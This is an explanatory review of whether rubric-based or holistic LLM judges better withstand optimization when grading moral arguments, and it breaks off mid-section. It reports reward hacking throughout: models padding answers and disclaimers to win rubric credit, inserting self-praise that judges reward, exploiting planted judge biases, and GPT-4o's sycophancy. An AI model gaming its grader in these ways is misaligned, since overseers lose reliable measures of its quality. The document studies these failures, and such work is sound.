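# Decomposed Rubrics and Holistic Judgment as Graders of Moral Arguments Under Optimization Pressure

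## What it means to grade a moral argument that was written to score well

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write moral arguments, for example that a doctor may sometimes lie to a frightened patient or that eating meat is wrong. Developers improve these arguments the same way they improve much of the models' other output. A grader scores each argument or ranks one above another, and training or selection then favours the arguments that did well. The grader can be a person, a language model or a procedure that combines them. People are slow and expensive, so developers mostly use a second language model, which researchers call a judge.

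When a model is trained on a grader's scores, it learns to write arguments that score high. An argument can score high because it is good or because it has features that this particular grader happens to reward, and training responds only to the score. Researchers disagree about which kind of grader's scores track quality for longest as training continues, one that works through a list of explicit criteria or one that reads the whole argument and gives an overall verdict.

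### Why there is no answer key

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result by comparing a number with the known answer or running code against tests. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, credits such checks with much of the recent progress in those fields, because a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a model's judgment. Moral questions rarely allow such a check. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning that philosophers helped to write, uses dilemmas with several defensible conclusions. A grader that compared conclusions with a stored answer would fail good arguments for other conclusions and pass bad arguments for the stored one.

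A grader can check whether a moral argument's factual premises are true and its inferences are valid, but an argument that passes both checks can still rest on a principle that half its readers reject.

Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* compares ethics with other fields where grading is hard. Nobody in 2025 could easily grade a forecast about AI in 2027, but one could collect shorter-term forecasts and check them against what happened. Carlsmith argues that ethics never provides this kind of feedback. One can observe people coming to agree on a view, but their agreement doesn't settle whether the view is right.

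*Can AI do philosophy?* by Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful. It proposes that philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, whatever they conclude, and that the improved systems then grade their successors. It also concedes that the process might never converge, because the ideal Kantian may be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian. Even if the plan produces a better grader, there is still no answer key, so the grader's verdict remains the only signal that training can use.

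### Three graders and one argument

Suppose someone asks whether Maya should report a colleague who padded his expenses to buy medicine for his child. A model argues that she should not. It states that thesis plainly and gives three clear premises: the child's need was urgent, the sum was small and the company is rich. It also raises and answers the objection that silence is unfair to honest colleagues. But the premises excuse the colleague without showing that Maya is free to keep quiet.

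A decomposed rubric is a list of criteria. The judge checks each one separately, and a fixed rule combines the verdicts. Harrell (2005), in *Grading According to a Rubric*, published the marking sheet that she developed for student philosophy papers, and four of its lines concern the core of the argument. Harrell marks each line on four levels. With plain yes-or-no verdicts, which are common in model training, and the points from her sample assignment, the argument about Maya would fare like this:

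| Criterion | Points available | Met? | Points earned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States a clear thesis | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Makes the premises clear | 15 | yes | 15 |
| Premises support the thesis | 15 | no | 0 |
| Considers counter-arguments and responds | 10 | yes | 10 |

The argument earns 30 out of 45 points. The judge didn't have to decide how much the missing support matters, because the point values were set in advance. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this explicit aggregation in *Rubrics as Rewards*. In their experiments on medicine and science, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question and labelled them by importance, with "essential" criteria weighted 1.0 and "optional" ones 0.3.

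For a rubric-guided overall score, the judge reads the same four criteria and their weights, then gives the argument a single mark from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation. If an argument's premises don't support its conclusion, the judge might give it a 3 even if the rest is good, or it might give it a 7.

In rubric-free judgment, the judge sees only the question and the argument, and again returns one mark. Gunjal and colleagues call their version Direct-Likert, after the rating scales used in questionnaires. A careful judge may notice the gap in the argument about Maya, but fluent prose may just as easily lead a judge to miss it, and the mark alone doesn't show which happened.

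The rubric-guided overall score therefore combines the criteria of the decomposed rubric with the free weighing of rubric-free judgment. Much of the debate confuses it with rubric-free judgment, since both produce one number and writers call both "holistic". *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses that word for a single verdict that does not divide quality into dimensions. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) uses it for a judge whose instructions list correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and robustness to style. On two of three question sets, Zhang's holistic judge was more accurate than a judge that broke the answer into claims and checked each one. This result does not show that judging without criteria works better, because the holistic judge was given criteria.

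When Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on medical questions using a judge without a rubric, it scored 23.9% on HealthBench, a test made of clinical conversations. When they used a judge that had read the criteria, the model scored 35.9%. HealthBench grades answers against lists of criteria that physicians wrote, so it may favor models trained with such lists. Still, a gap of twelve points is enough reason to distinguish between the two graders.

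### Selection and training

Optimization pressure is how strongly selection or training pushes outputs towards a higher score from the grader. It comes in two common forms.

Best-of-n selection doesn't change the model. The model writes n arguments on the same question, the grader scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The optimization pressure is mild when n is 4, but when n is in the thousands, the winner is likely to suit this grader unusually well, either because it is a good argument or because the grader overrates it.

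Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In Gunjal and colleagues' set-up, the model writes 16 answers to each question and a judge scores all of them. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for that question, then adjusts the model to make above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. The adjusted model writes the next batch. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), whose main experiments concern medical advice, ran 300 rounds with 64 questions a round and 8 answers to each question, for a total of more than 150,000 graded answers.

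Training compares each argument's score only with the others in its group, so a judge that is equally generous to every argument does no harm. But if 16 arguments about Maya reason equally well and one earns an extra point by tacking on another objection, training will reinforce that addition. Best-of-n selection can only choose among arguments the model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can make a rare trick common.

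### When the score and the quality part

The proxy score is the number that selection or training raises. It stands in for a quality that nobody can measure directly. Reward hacking means raising the proxy score while the intended quality stalls or falls. In an early demonstration, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) showed that real quality rose and then fell as either selection or training optimized a learned reward.

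"Real quality" in that experiment meant the score of a larger reward model that stood in for human raters. Every study of reward hacking needs a stand-in for real quality, and a common choice is a reference judge, a stronger grader that isn't used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a reference judge and treats it as the best available estimate of quality rather than as ground truth. This caution matters more for moral arguments, because the stand-in's score is one more opinion about the argument, though possibly a better one.

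### Two rival claims

One claim is that explicit criteria show the optimizer what to fake. In the usual set-up only the judge reads the rubric, but the model in training can still learn what is on it because the score responds to each line. Under Harrell's points, a paragraph beginning "One might object" can earn 10 points out of 45 if the judge accepts it, however feeble the objection, and training can discover such rewards one at a time. A judge also has to be able to check each line in isolation, and the most important quality of a moral argument may not be something that can be checked that way. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, say that moral reasoning means organising the relevant considerations coherently, not piling up as many as possible. An overall judge gives no points for separate parts, so the surest way to impress it should be to improve the whole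 argument. *RubricArmor* (2026), which proposes a method for repairing rubrics before training, warns that models learn to satisfy the letter of a rubric while the overall quality of their answers declines.

Teachers have long had the same worry. Harrell's teaching assistants feared that her sheet gave "too much away" and that papers would become mechanical. She replied that students have to master the basics before they can be creative. Her reply is a good one for students, who will later write for other readers, but a model in training writes for the same kind of grader throughout.

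The opposing claim is that an overall judgment is noisier and just as exploitable. A judge without written criteria still responds to particular features of an answer, and Wolfe lists some of them: its length, its position when the judge sees two, and whether the judge's own model wrote it. Nobody chose these criteria or wrote them down, so nobody can strike them out. An overall mark also forces the judge to merge many dimensions into one number. *Prosa* (2026), a test of chatbots in Brazilian Portuguese, argues that this makes scores harder to reproduce, hides the reasons behind them and requires a strong judge. On this view, optimization exploits the hidden criteria anyway, and leaving them unwritten only hides them from the people trying to supervise it.

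Gunjal and colleagues offer some evidence for the second half of that argument. They paired medical answers that practitioners had approved with versions they had deliberately altered, and had judges of various sizes score both. Judges of every size scored the approved answer higher more often when they had the rubric, and small judges improved most. But no model had been optimized against the judges, so the test measures only their accuracy on ordinary answers. A grader can be accurate on those and still misgrade answers optimized to score well.

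Both claims could be true. A model may be able to game a rubric by adding the listed items, and a holistic grader by adopting a tone that makes a good overall impression. The practical question would then be which kind of gaming does more damage. As late as May 2026, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) described how well rubric grading resists such gaming as underexplored. Most of the experiments since then concern medicine, science, dialogue and writing, so applying their results to ethics requires further argument.

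### What "withstands better" can mean

People who say one grader withstands optimization better than another may mean any of three things, and a grader can do well on one and badly on the others.

**How soon real quality starts to fall** depends on how much optimization pressure it takes to reach the peak. Researchers often measure this pressure by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the model's distribution of possible answers has moved from where it began. For best-of-n selection the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly, from about 1.8 for the best of 16 answers to 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) modeled how much pressure is safe for a learned reward, and found that the amount grows only with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used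 to train it. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the safe amount. The rewards they studied were learned from overall preferences, with no list of criteria, so the result gives no figure for rubrics. A fair comparison would also have to use the same optimization method for both graders, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning takes far more divergence than best-of-n selection to produce a similar effect.

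*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a small model on medical questions against a decomposed rubric with a weighted sum. The model's score on the kind of criteria it was trained for rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 before training to 26.0 after. The size of such a drop matters most to a developer who cannot tell when to stop training. A developer who can stop when quality peaks may reasonably prefer a grader that stays reliable for longer and then fails badly, while everyone else should want one that fails less severely.

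In that medical study, the usual published score went up, so a developer watching only that score would have seen progress. The physicians' criteria showed the decline, and judges who saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers. *Rubric Dropout* describes a way to catch such a split early. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge grade the same answers, and the researchers track the gap between the two scores and the share of criteria that the training judge passes but the stronger judge rejects. A decomposed rubric helps here because it shows which criteria the judges disagree on, while two holistic scores can diverge without any indication of why. This advantage depends on the second grader having different weaknesses, which is hard to guarantee in ethics. A stronger judge may share the weaker one's preference for fluent, balanced-sounding prose, and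 then both scores would rise while the arguments got worse.

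## How a list of criteria is exploited

### From verdicts to a score

Once the judge has answered yes or no to each criterion in a decomposed rubric, a formula adds up the weights of the criteria that got a yes and divides by the total weight:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, each w is a weight, and each s is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, so the score runs from 0 to 1. *Rubric Dropout* uses this formula in training, and Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, use a weighted sum as a baseline and add refinements. Some rubrics also list faults. For *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, experts gave each criterion a whole-number weight between −10 and 10, so an answer could lose points for discussing an irrelevant section of tax law.

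Suppose the question is again whether Maya should report the colleague who padded his expenses, and the rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. Three concern support, three concern objections and four concern coverage. Argument A rests only on Maya's promise to keep the matter to herself. It shows why the promise binds her and answers the objection that a promise can't cancel a duty to others. Argument B mentions everyone affected, but its premises only give reasons to excuse the colleague and don't establish that Maya may keep quiet. It also acknowledges that honest colleagues might object but includes no reply to them.

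| Criterion | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. States its premises | yes | yes |
| 2. Premises are plausible | yes | yes |
| 3. Premises support the conclusion | yes | no |
| 4. Raises a serious objection | yes | yes |
| 5. States the objection fairly | yes | yes |
| 6. Answers the objection | yes | no |
| 7. Considers the honest colleagues | no | yes |
| 8. Considers the company's owners | no | yes |
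| 9. Considers the risk to Maya's own job | no | yes |
| 10. Considers options between reporting and silence | no | yes |
| **Score** | **0.6** | **0.8** |

Most readers would call A the better argument, but best-of-n selection would keep B. In reinforcement learning, if these two were the whole group, their average score would be 0.7, and the update would make arguments like B more likely and arguments like A less likely.

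B wins even though the judge made no mistake and the rubric lists both things B gets wrong. The score is a sum, so points on some criteria make up for points lost on others. The four points for coverage outweigh the one for support and the one for answering the objection, although mentioning the company's owners takes only a sentence and supporting B's conclusion would take a different argument.

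Changing the weights can put A ahead, but adding coverage criteria can undo this. A wins if criteria 3 and 6 each count for more than twice as much as the others. It also wins, by 0.83 to 0.72, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used, if the first six criteria are essential (1.0 each) and the four coverage criteria optional (0.3 each). But coverage criteria are easy to write, and with seven of them B leads again, by 0.75 to 0.74. A rubric of thirteen criteria is well within the range those experiments used. The researchers' instructions to the model that wrote the rubrics define an essential criterion as one whose omission "invalidates the response", but under a weighted sum, an argument that fails to meet one loses only that criterion's weight. A formula that withheld credit until an argument met every essential criterion would fit the definition better, though it has drawbacks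 of its own.

The score can be wrong in two other ways. A lenient judge might accept B's mention of the honest colleagues as an answer to their objection, which would raise B's score to 0.9. The rubric may also omit something that matters. None of the ten criteria covers whether the argument stays on the question, so digressions could triple B's length without lowering its score.

### Credit for things that aren't there

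A judge that occasionally passes a criterion it should fail does little harm until a model trains against it. The most detailed measurements of what happens then come from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI. They trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric. They ran the training twice for each subject, changing only the judge, with GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one.

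A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as the reference judge, checking the same answers against the same criteria. The panel's scores used the same formula as the training judge's, so any gap between them had to come from different verdicts. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

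Mahmoud and colleagues then defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four, the rate is 40%. Counting only new credits isolates what the model is learning at that point in training. Requiring unanimity makes the estimate cautious, because a criterion that only two members reject doesn't count as exploited.

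Under the weak judge, the share of newly earned credit that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge but trained models two and four times as large, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

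Training with the weak judge produced real gains at first. The model's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% in the first 200 steps, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, while its score from the weak judge kept rising. The model trained with the strong judge scored 31.6% at step 450.

The two judges are closer in accuracy on ordinary answers than these results would suggest. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared both with human experts on answers from older models, using a 100-point measure that weighs passes and fails equally. In medicine, the weak judge scored 76.3 and the strong one 80.2, about the same as the panel members. Yet in training, the weak judge gave roughly seven times as many false credits as the strong one. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with experts would see a four-point difference and might reasonably take the cheaper model.

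The false credits, 53,447 of them across the four runs, fell into three groups of similar size. A language model sorted them, using the judge's explanation for each pass and the panel's explanations for rejecting it. The examples below are moral counterparts of what it found in medicine and science:

- **Partly met criteria (36%).** The criterion has several parts and the judge settles for some of them. Asked whether an argument raises and answers an objection, it passes one that only raises it.
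- **Unstated content (35%).** The judge supplies what the answer left out. The argument mentions that the sum was small, and the judge fills in why a small sum would make silence permissible.
- **Near misses (29%).** The judge accepts a related claim in place of the one the criterion asks for, such as a case for excusing the colleague where the criterion wanted a case for Maya's silence.

This mix of mistakes hardly changed over training and was nearly identical for the weak and the strong judge, though the strong judge made fewer of them.

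Partly met criteria can be split into separate ones, which makes each check easier for the judge but also allows compensation. When "raises an objection" and "answers it" are separate lines, an argument that only raises an objection gets half the credit from a judge who has read everything correctly, as argument B did.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges that differ in many ways at once, so their runs can't show which weakness the model was exploiting at a given moment. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead planted known biases in a rubric judge, which reliably led to reward hacking. Because they knew the bias, they could see when the score diverged from quality. They distinguish how easily a model discovers a bias from how much it can gain by exploiting it. This matters for rubrics because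 even a large loophole does no damage if the model never discovers it.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

Judging errors explain only part of the problem, so a better judge would not fully solve it. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical model that had trained under the strong judge. The panel of three judges compared its answers to 500 questions with the untrained model's answers, once with the rubric and once without. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

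Their marks for separate dimensions, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model gained and lost:

| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

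Answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. All three panel members agreed on the direction of the main changes, and each one's verdicts, taken alone, favored the untrained model. Using a stronger judge in training reduced the fall in overall quality, as scored by GPT-5.4, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in the science run, the mildest case, the trained model won the overall comparison on only 37.6% of questions.

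Mahmoud and colleagues call the second comparison "rubric-free", which is a little misleading. The instructions named five dimensions of quality and described what high and low marks on each look like. The judges also had to count false claims and mark a long answer with several errors below a shorter accurate one. This is close to a rubric-guided overall score with very general criteria, and it penalizes the fault that the trained model had developed. The comparison was also uneven because the model had trained against the rubric and never against the overall judgment. The result therefore shows that the rubric score had stopped tracking quality, but not that an overall judgment would have tracked it better if it had been the training target.

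The rubric may have missed so much because most of its weight was on presence criteria, which an answer meets by including something. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model separate these from absence criteria, which an answer meets by avoiding a fault, across all 12,956 criteria for the 500 questions. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with about 1% left over. A criterion's wording decides its type. Under the rules in *Eat Your Precision* (2026), which proposes a training objective meant to curb this kind of hacking, "correctly states that X" is a presence criterion because it requires X to appear, while "contains no errors" is an absence criterion.

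During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Under the rubric's weights, the gain on presence criteria was worth about 13 points out of 100. The absence criteria that the untrained model met were worth about 4 points in total, so the model could have failed every absence criterion after training and still scored well above where it started.

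The largest gain was on criteria asking for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, yet the panel's mark for safety fell slightly. The model had learned to advise people to see a doctor, but its answers had not become safer. Across training, answers to a given question tended to be longer when they met more presence criteria (a correlation of 0.53), while meeting absence criteria had no such link with length. Longer answers made more claims and so more false ones. The share of claims that were false was unrelated to presence criteria, which suggests that false claims increased because the model said more, not because it became less accurate.

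These are correlations from one training run per set-up, so the imbalance is only a plausible cause of the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the analysis on HealthBench questions, where absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. The same model's overall quality fell by only 0.24 points there, and they note that smaller effects fit a more balanced rubric. But the judges scored overall quality without seeing any rubric, so the rubric's balance can't explain the smaller drop, which probably comes from the questions instead. A proper test would change the weights, train again and see whether the decline shrinks. Mahmoud and colleagues list such experiments as the next step.

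### Why qualities left off the list decline

Economists have long studied a similar problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect teaching curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression in favour of whatever was on the test, and argued that a fixed salary would do less harm.

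Holmstrom and Milgrom model a worker who divides attention between tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one example, a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time but can't measure care and courtesy. They assume that an hour of attention is equally burdensome to the contractor whichever task it goes to, that the job is worthless if care gets no attention, and that the contractor will do a certain amount of work for a flat fee, dividing it as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for finishing on time, the contractor earns more with every hour moved from care to speed, so care gets no attention and the job loses all its value. The best contract therefore pays a fixed fee and no bonus, even if speed can be measured perfectly.

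The result depends on each assumption, and it changes if the tasks help each other. In the teaching example, the numerator of the formula for the best bonus is B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂). B₁ is what a little more effort on the measured task is worth to the employer, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. C₂₂ is how quickly extra effort on the unmeasured task becomes harder, and C₁₂ is how much effort on one task makes extra effort on the other harder. When the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus shrinks, sometimes to zero or below. When work on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and the employer should reward the measured task more strongly than if the other task didn't exist.

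For a trained model, the flat fee corresponds to the quality it has before training on the rubric, and the bonus corresponds to the rubric score. Whether the score does harm depends on which qualities compete. In medical answers, coverage competes with conciseness almost by definition, and with correctness because every added claim could be wrong. In a moral argument, some qualities may improve each other. A model that learns to answer objections well has to identify weaknesses in its own premises, which could improve the support for its conclusion even if no criterion mentioned support. Coverage looks more like a competitor, since an argument that mentions everyone has less room to develop any one reason. The medical and science experiments don't show how strong either effect is in ethics.

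Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study the same problem without a wage. A person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. An optimizer maximizes a score that depends on only some of them. Resources are finite, so beyond some point it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Their first theorem is that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the score will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the optimizer could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that counts toward the score, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

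One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designer wants to maximize the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, so the best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the score counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each of those and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation the total rises at first and then falls, much as the medical model's HealthBench score did under the weak judge.

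A second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to get bad enough. This theorem is hard to apply to graded prose, because there are limits to how irrelevant or long an argument can be. The first theorem fits better, though it assumes that optimization runs to the end. The medical model was trained for five passes through the questions, with a small penalty for drifting from the original model and a maximum answer length. Its conciseness score fell from 5.71 to 2.80 on a scale with a minimum of 1, so the model moved in the direction the theorem predicts but stopped partway.

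### Patching the list

People who favour rubrics can fairly answer much of this criticism by pointing out that the criteria are visible, so a developer who catches a model exploiting one can rewrite it or add another.

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Early on, the model began adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge rewarded them. The researchers then added two criteria to every rubric. One required the answer to be free of odd artifacts such as long self-evaluations, and the other required it to be complete, with its last sentence intact. They report that this solved the problem. When they removed the two criteria, the self-praise and overlong answers came back. The comparison was qualitative, but it is decent evidence that the added criteria had prevented these problems.

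Correcting the rubric can't help if the judge misreads the correction. They also trained the judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with experts from 0.515 to 0.728 (the maximum is 1), and they found the retrained judge harder to fool.

To build their defence, Huang and colleagues collected answers with suspiciously high scores from early training runs, sorted the tricks in them into recurring patterns and wrote a separate rubric to catch them. This rubric gives a score of zero to any answer that opens by praising the user's question or that praises itself, however many other criteria it meets. They report that training then ran longer without the sudden jumps in reward that had ruined earlier runs. However, the rubric checks for praise of the question only in the first sentence, so it would miss the same praise in the second. Developers could combine such defences with the repairs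 that *RubricArmor* makes before training.

Patching also has some theoretical support. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a person who can revise the score at regular intervals. At each revision, the person chooses to score the attributes where a small gain is currently worth the most for the resources it takes. If the optimizer moves slowly enough between revisions, each stretch of optimization leaves the person better off, until the attributes just on and just off the list are equally worth improving. The guarantee also assumes that the optimizer never lowers an omitted attribute without using the resources this frees. Without that assumption, the safest policy in their model is to switch the optimizer off at once. The person must also see the true state of all the attributes at every revision. A developer of moral arguments would need some other way to tell that the arguments had got worse.

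These patches caught tricks that were easy to recognise, such as self-praise, which is out of place in almost any answer and can be found with a simple check. The medical model's decline was harder to notice because nothing in its answers looked like cheating. They were long, thorough and full of disclaimers, and their high rubric scores looked like success. The problem became apparent only when a second set of judges assessed the answers.

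Faults are also harder to list in advance than merits. A physician can write down most of what a good answer to a given medical question should contain, but the possible errors depend on what the model writes. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), which tests how well models handle Saudi dialect and culture, uses the same positive criteria for every model but bases the negative criteria on the errors each model made. That works for a test with 31 prompts and one answer from each model. In training, the model writes thousands of new answers and keeps changing, so a list of its old errors goes out of date. Gunjal and colleagues include "pitfall" criteria for common mistakes, but the model that writes the rubric is given only the question and a reference answer, so it has to predict which mistakes will occur.

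*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) describes the problem more generally by comparing rewards to contracts. Economists and legal scholars have long known that a contract can't cover every situation, and the paper argues that a reward has the same gaps however carefully someone writes it. Human workers fill many of the gaps in a contract themselves, because they know which ways of meeting the terms other people would consider wrong. For example, a contractor knows that leaving a mess is wrong even if the contract never mentions tidiness. A weighted sum gives a model no reason to act on that kind of knowledge.

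A rubric writer can replace a list of specific faults with a broad criterion, such as "contains no incorrect statements" or, for moral arguments, "the premises support the conclusion". Such a criterion covers faults that nobody foresaw but is much harder to check. In the medical run, the share of broad correctness criteria that the trained model met rose slightly, from 36.2% to 39.1%, even as the panel's own score for factual correctness fell by 0.85 points. Those criteria carried only 3.6% of the weight, and some may have concerned narrower points, so the mismatch is only weak evidence. Still, a judge has to follow the whole argument and form a view of it to decide whether the premises support the conclusion. Its verdict on that criterion is therefore an overall judgment, with whatever weaknesses its overall judgments have.

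## How an overall judgment is exploited

Rubric-free judgment is attractive mainly because the judge can penalize a fault nobody listed, such as the digressions that the ten criteria for Maya's case did not cover. This is roughly why the panel preferred the untrained medical model when it judged without the rubric.

Something similar happened at OpenAI in April 2025, before it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update did well on formal evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers still thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later, because the model was validating users' doubts and urging them to act on impulse. The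 testers hadn't said exactly what was wrong, but their overall impression was a better warning than the formal evaluations.

Nobody had trained the model to please those testers, though, and an overall judgment may catch much less once it becomes the training target.

### Quality, bias and noise

A grader's score is the sum of three parts:

score = quality + bias + noise

Wang and colleagues use this equation for judges that follow a rubric, and it fits overall judgments equally well. Quality is what the grader is supposed to measure. Noise is the error that changes when the same grader marks the same text again. Bias is the error that recurs each time, such as an extra point for a confident tone.

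Suppose a model writes 16 arguments about Maya and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Quality varies among the arguments with a standard deviation of 1, and all three parts of the score are independent and follow normal distributions. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and each part of the score contributes to that lead in proportion to its variance:

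average gain in a part = 1.77 × (variance of that part) / (standard deviation of the whole score)

| Grader | Gain in quality | Gain in bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No errors | 1.77 | 0 |
| Noise with variance 1 | 1.25 | 0 |
| The same noise, averaged over four gradings | 1.58 | 0 |
| Style bias with variance 4, no noise | 0.79 | 3.16 |

When the grader's noise is as large as the spread of quality, the developer loses less than a third of the possible gain, and averaging four gradings recovers more than half of that loss. The grader in the last row has no noise, but its bias toward a style unrelated to quality affects the score twice as much as quality does. The winning argument is therefore very much in that style but only slightly better than average.

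Regrading doesn't reduce bias. If the grader in the last row also had noise with variance 1, the gain in quality would be 0.72, and endless regrading would only bring it back to 0.79. The gain in style would rise from 2.88 to 3.16, because removing the noise also makes the grader favor style more consistently.

Language models used as judges are often consistent but biased. In a test of essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that each judge's scores were consistent but erred in a direction particular to that judge. Between 38% and 100% of the variation on regrading came from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Setting the temperature to zero removed that variation but barely changed how severe each judge was. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared judges on several tests and found that the one that repeated its own verdicts most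 consistently was also among those most influenced by the order in which it saw two answers.

In reinforcement learning, noise and bias differ even more, because the model can learn to trigger a recurring error but not a random one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that when a pass-or-fail grader errs at random, the training signal is multiplied by 1 minus the rate of false passes minus the rate of false fails. If 15% of verdicts flip in each direction, 70% of the signal remains and still points the right way. In experiments reported in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), random flips up to that rate did little damage. In others, on arithmetic, false passes that followed a pattern left models stuck at a mediocre level or made their performance collapse, and the pattern mattered more than the overall error rate. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) sorts recurring errors by which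 of the three outcomes in its title they produce. All these tasks have answer keys, but the reasoning also applies to tasks without them.

Noise is a weaker objection to overall judgments than bias, because a developer can reduce noise by paying for more gradings but has to find a bias before correcting it.

### When quality actually falls

Even the grader that strongly favoured style chose an argument of above-average quality. Selection lowers quality only if the favoured feature comes at the expense of quality. Suppose that each extra style point goes with 0.3 points less quality, perhaps because elegant phrasing replaces reasons. The winner of 16 is then about 0.22 points worse than the average argument, although it has the highest score. The break-even point in this example is a loss of 0.25 quality points per style point, and if the loss is smaller, selection still improves quality a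 little.

With normal distributions, heavier selection only magnifies whichever of these happens, so if the best of 16 is better than average, the best of 1,000 is better still. The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed must therefore have another cause. One possibility is that adding more of the feature does little harm at first but does more later. A second objection may improve an argument, but a sixth leaves less room for answering any of them.

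Another possibility is that very large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as quality plus an independent error. As selection demands higher scores, expected quality keeps rising if large errors are rare enough and quality has no upper limit. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are relatively common, and extreme quality is much rarer than extreme error, then an enormous score almost always comes from an enormous error, and expected quality falls back to the average the model started with. It doesn't fall below that average unless there is also a trade-off between quality and error.

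Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two openly available reward models and found mostly light ones. Their reassuring result also requires errors to be independent of quality, which they doubt is true in practice. If a judge gives marks from 0 to 9, no error can exceed nine points, so the strict version of the heavy-tail problem can't arise. But a 9 for a worthless answer is still the largest error the scale allows, and a model needs only one reliable way to get it.

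### Biases planted on purpose

Wang and colleagues built a test environment called CHERRL to plant biases in a judge. One judge scored each answer against a rubric. A second judge checked only for a chosen feature, such as a passage praising the answer itself, and added a bonus when it found one. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the sum of the score and the bonus, and tracked the two separately.

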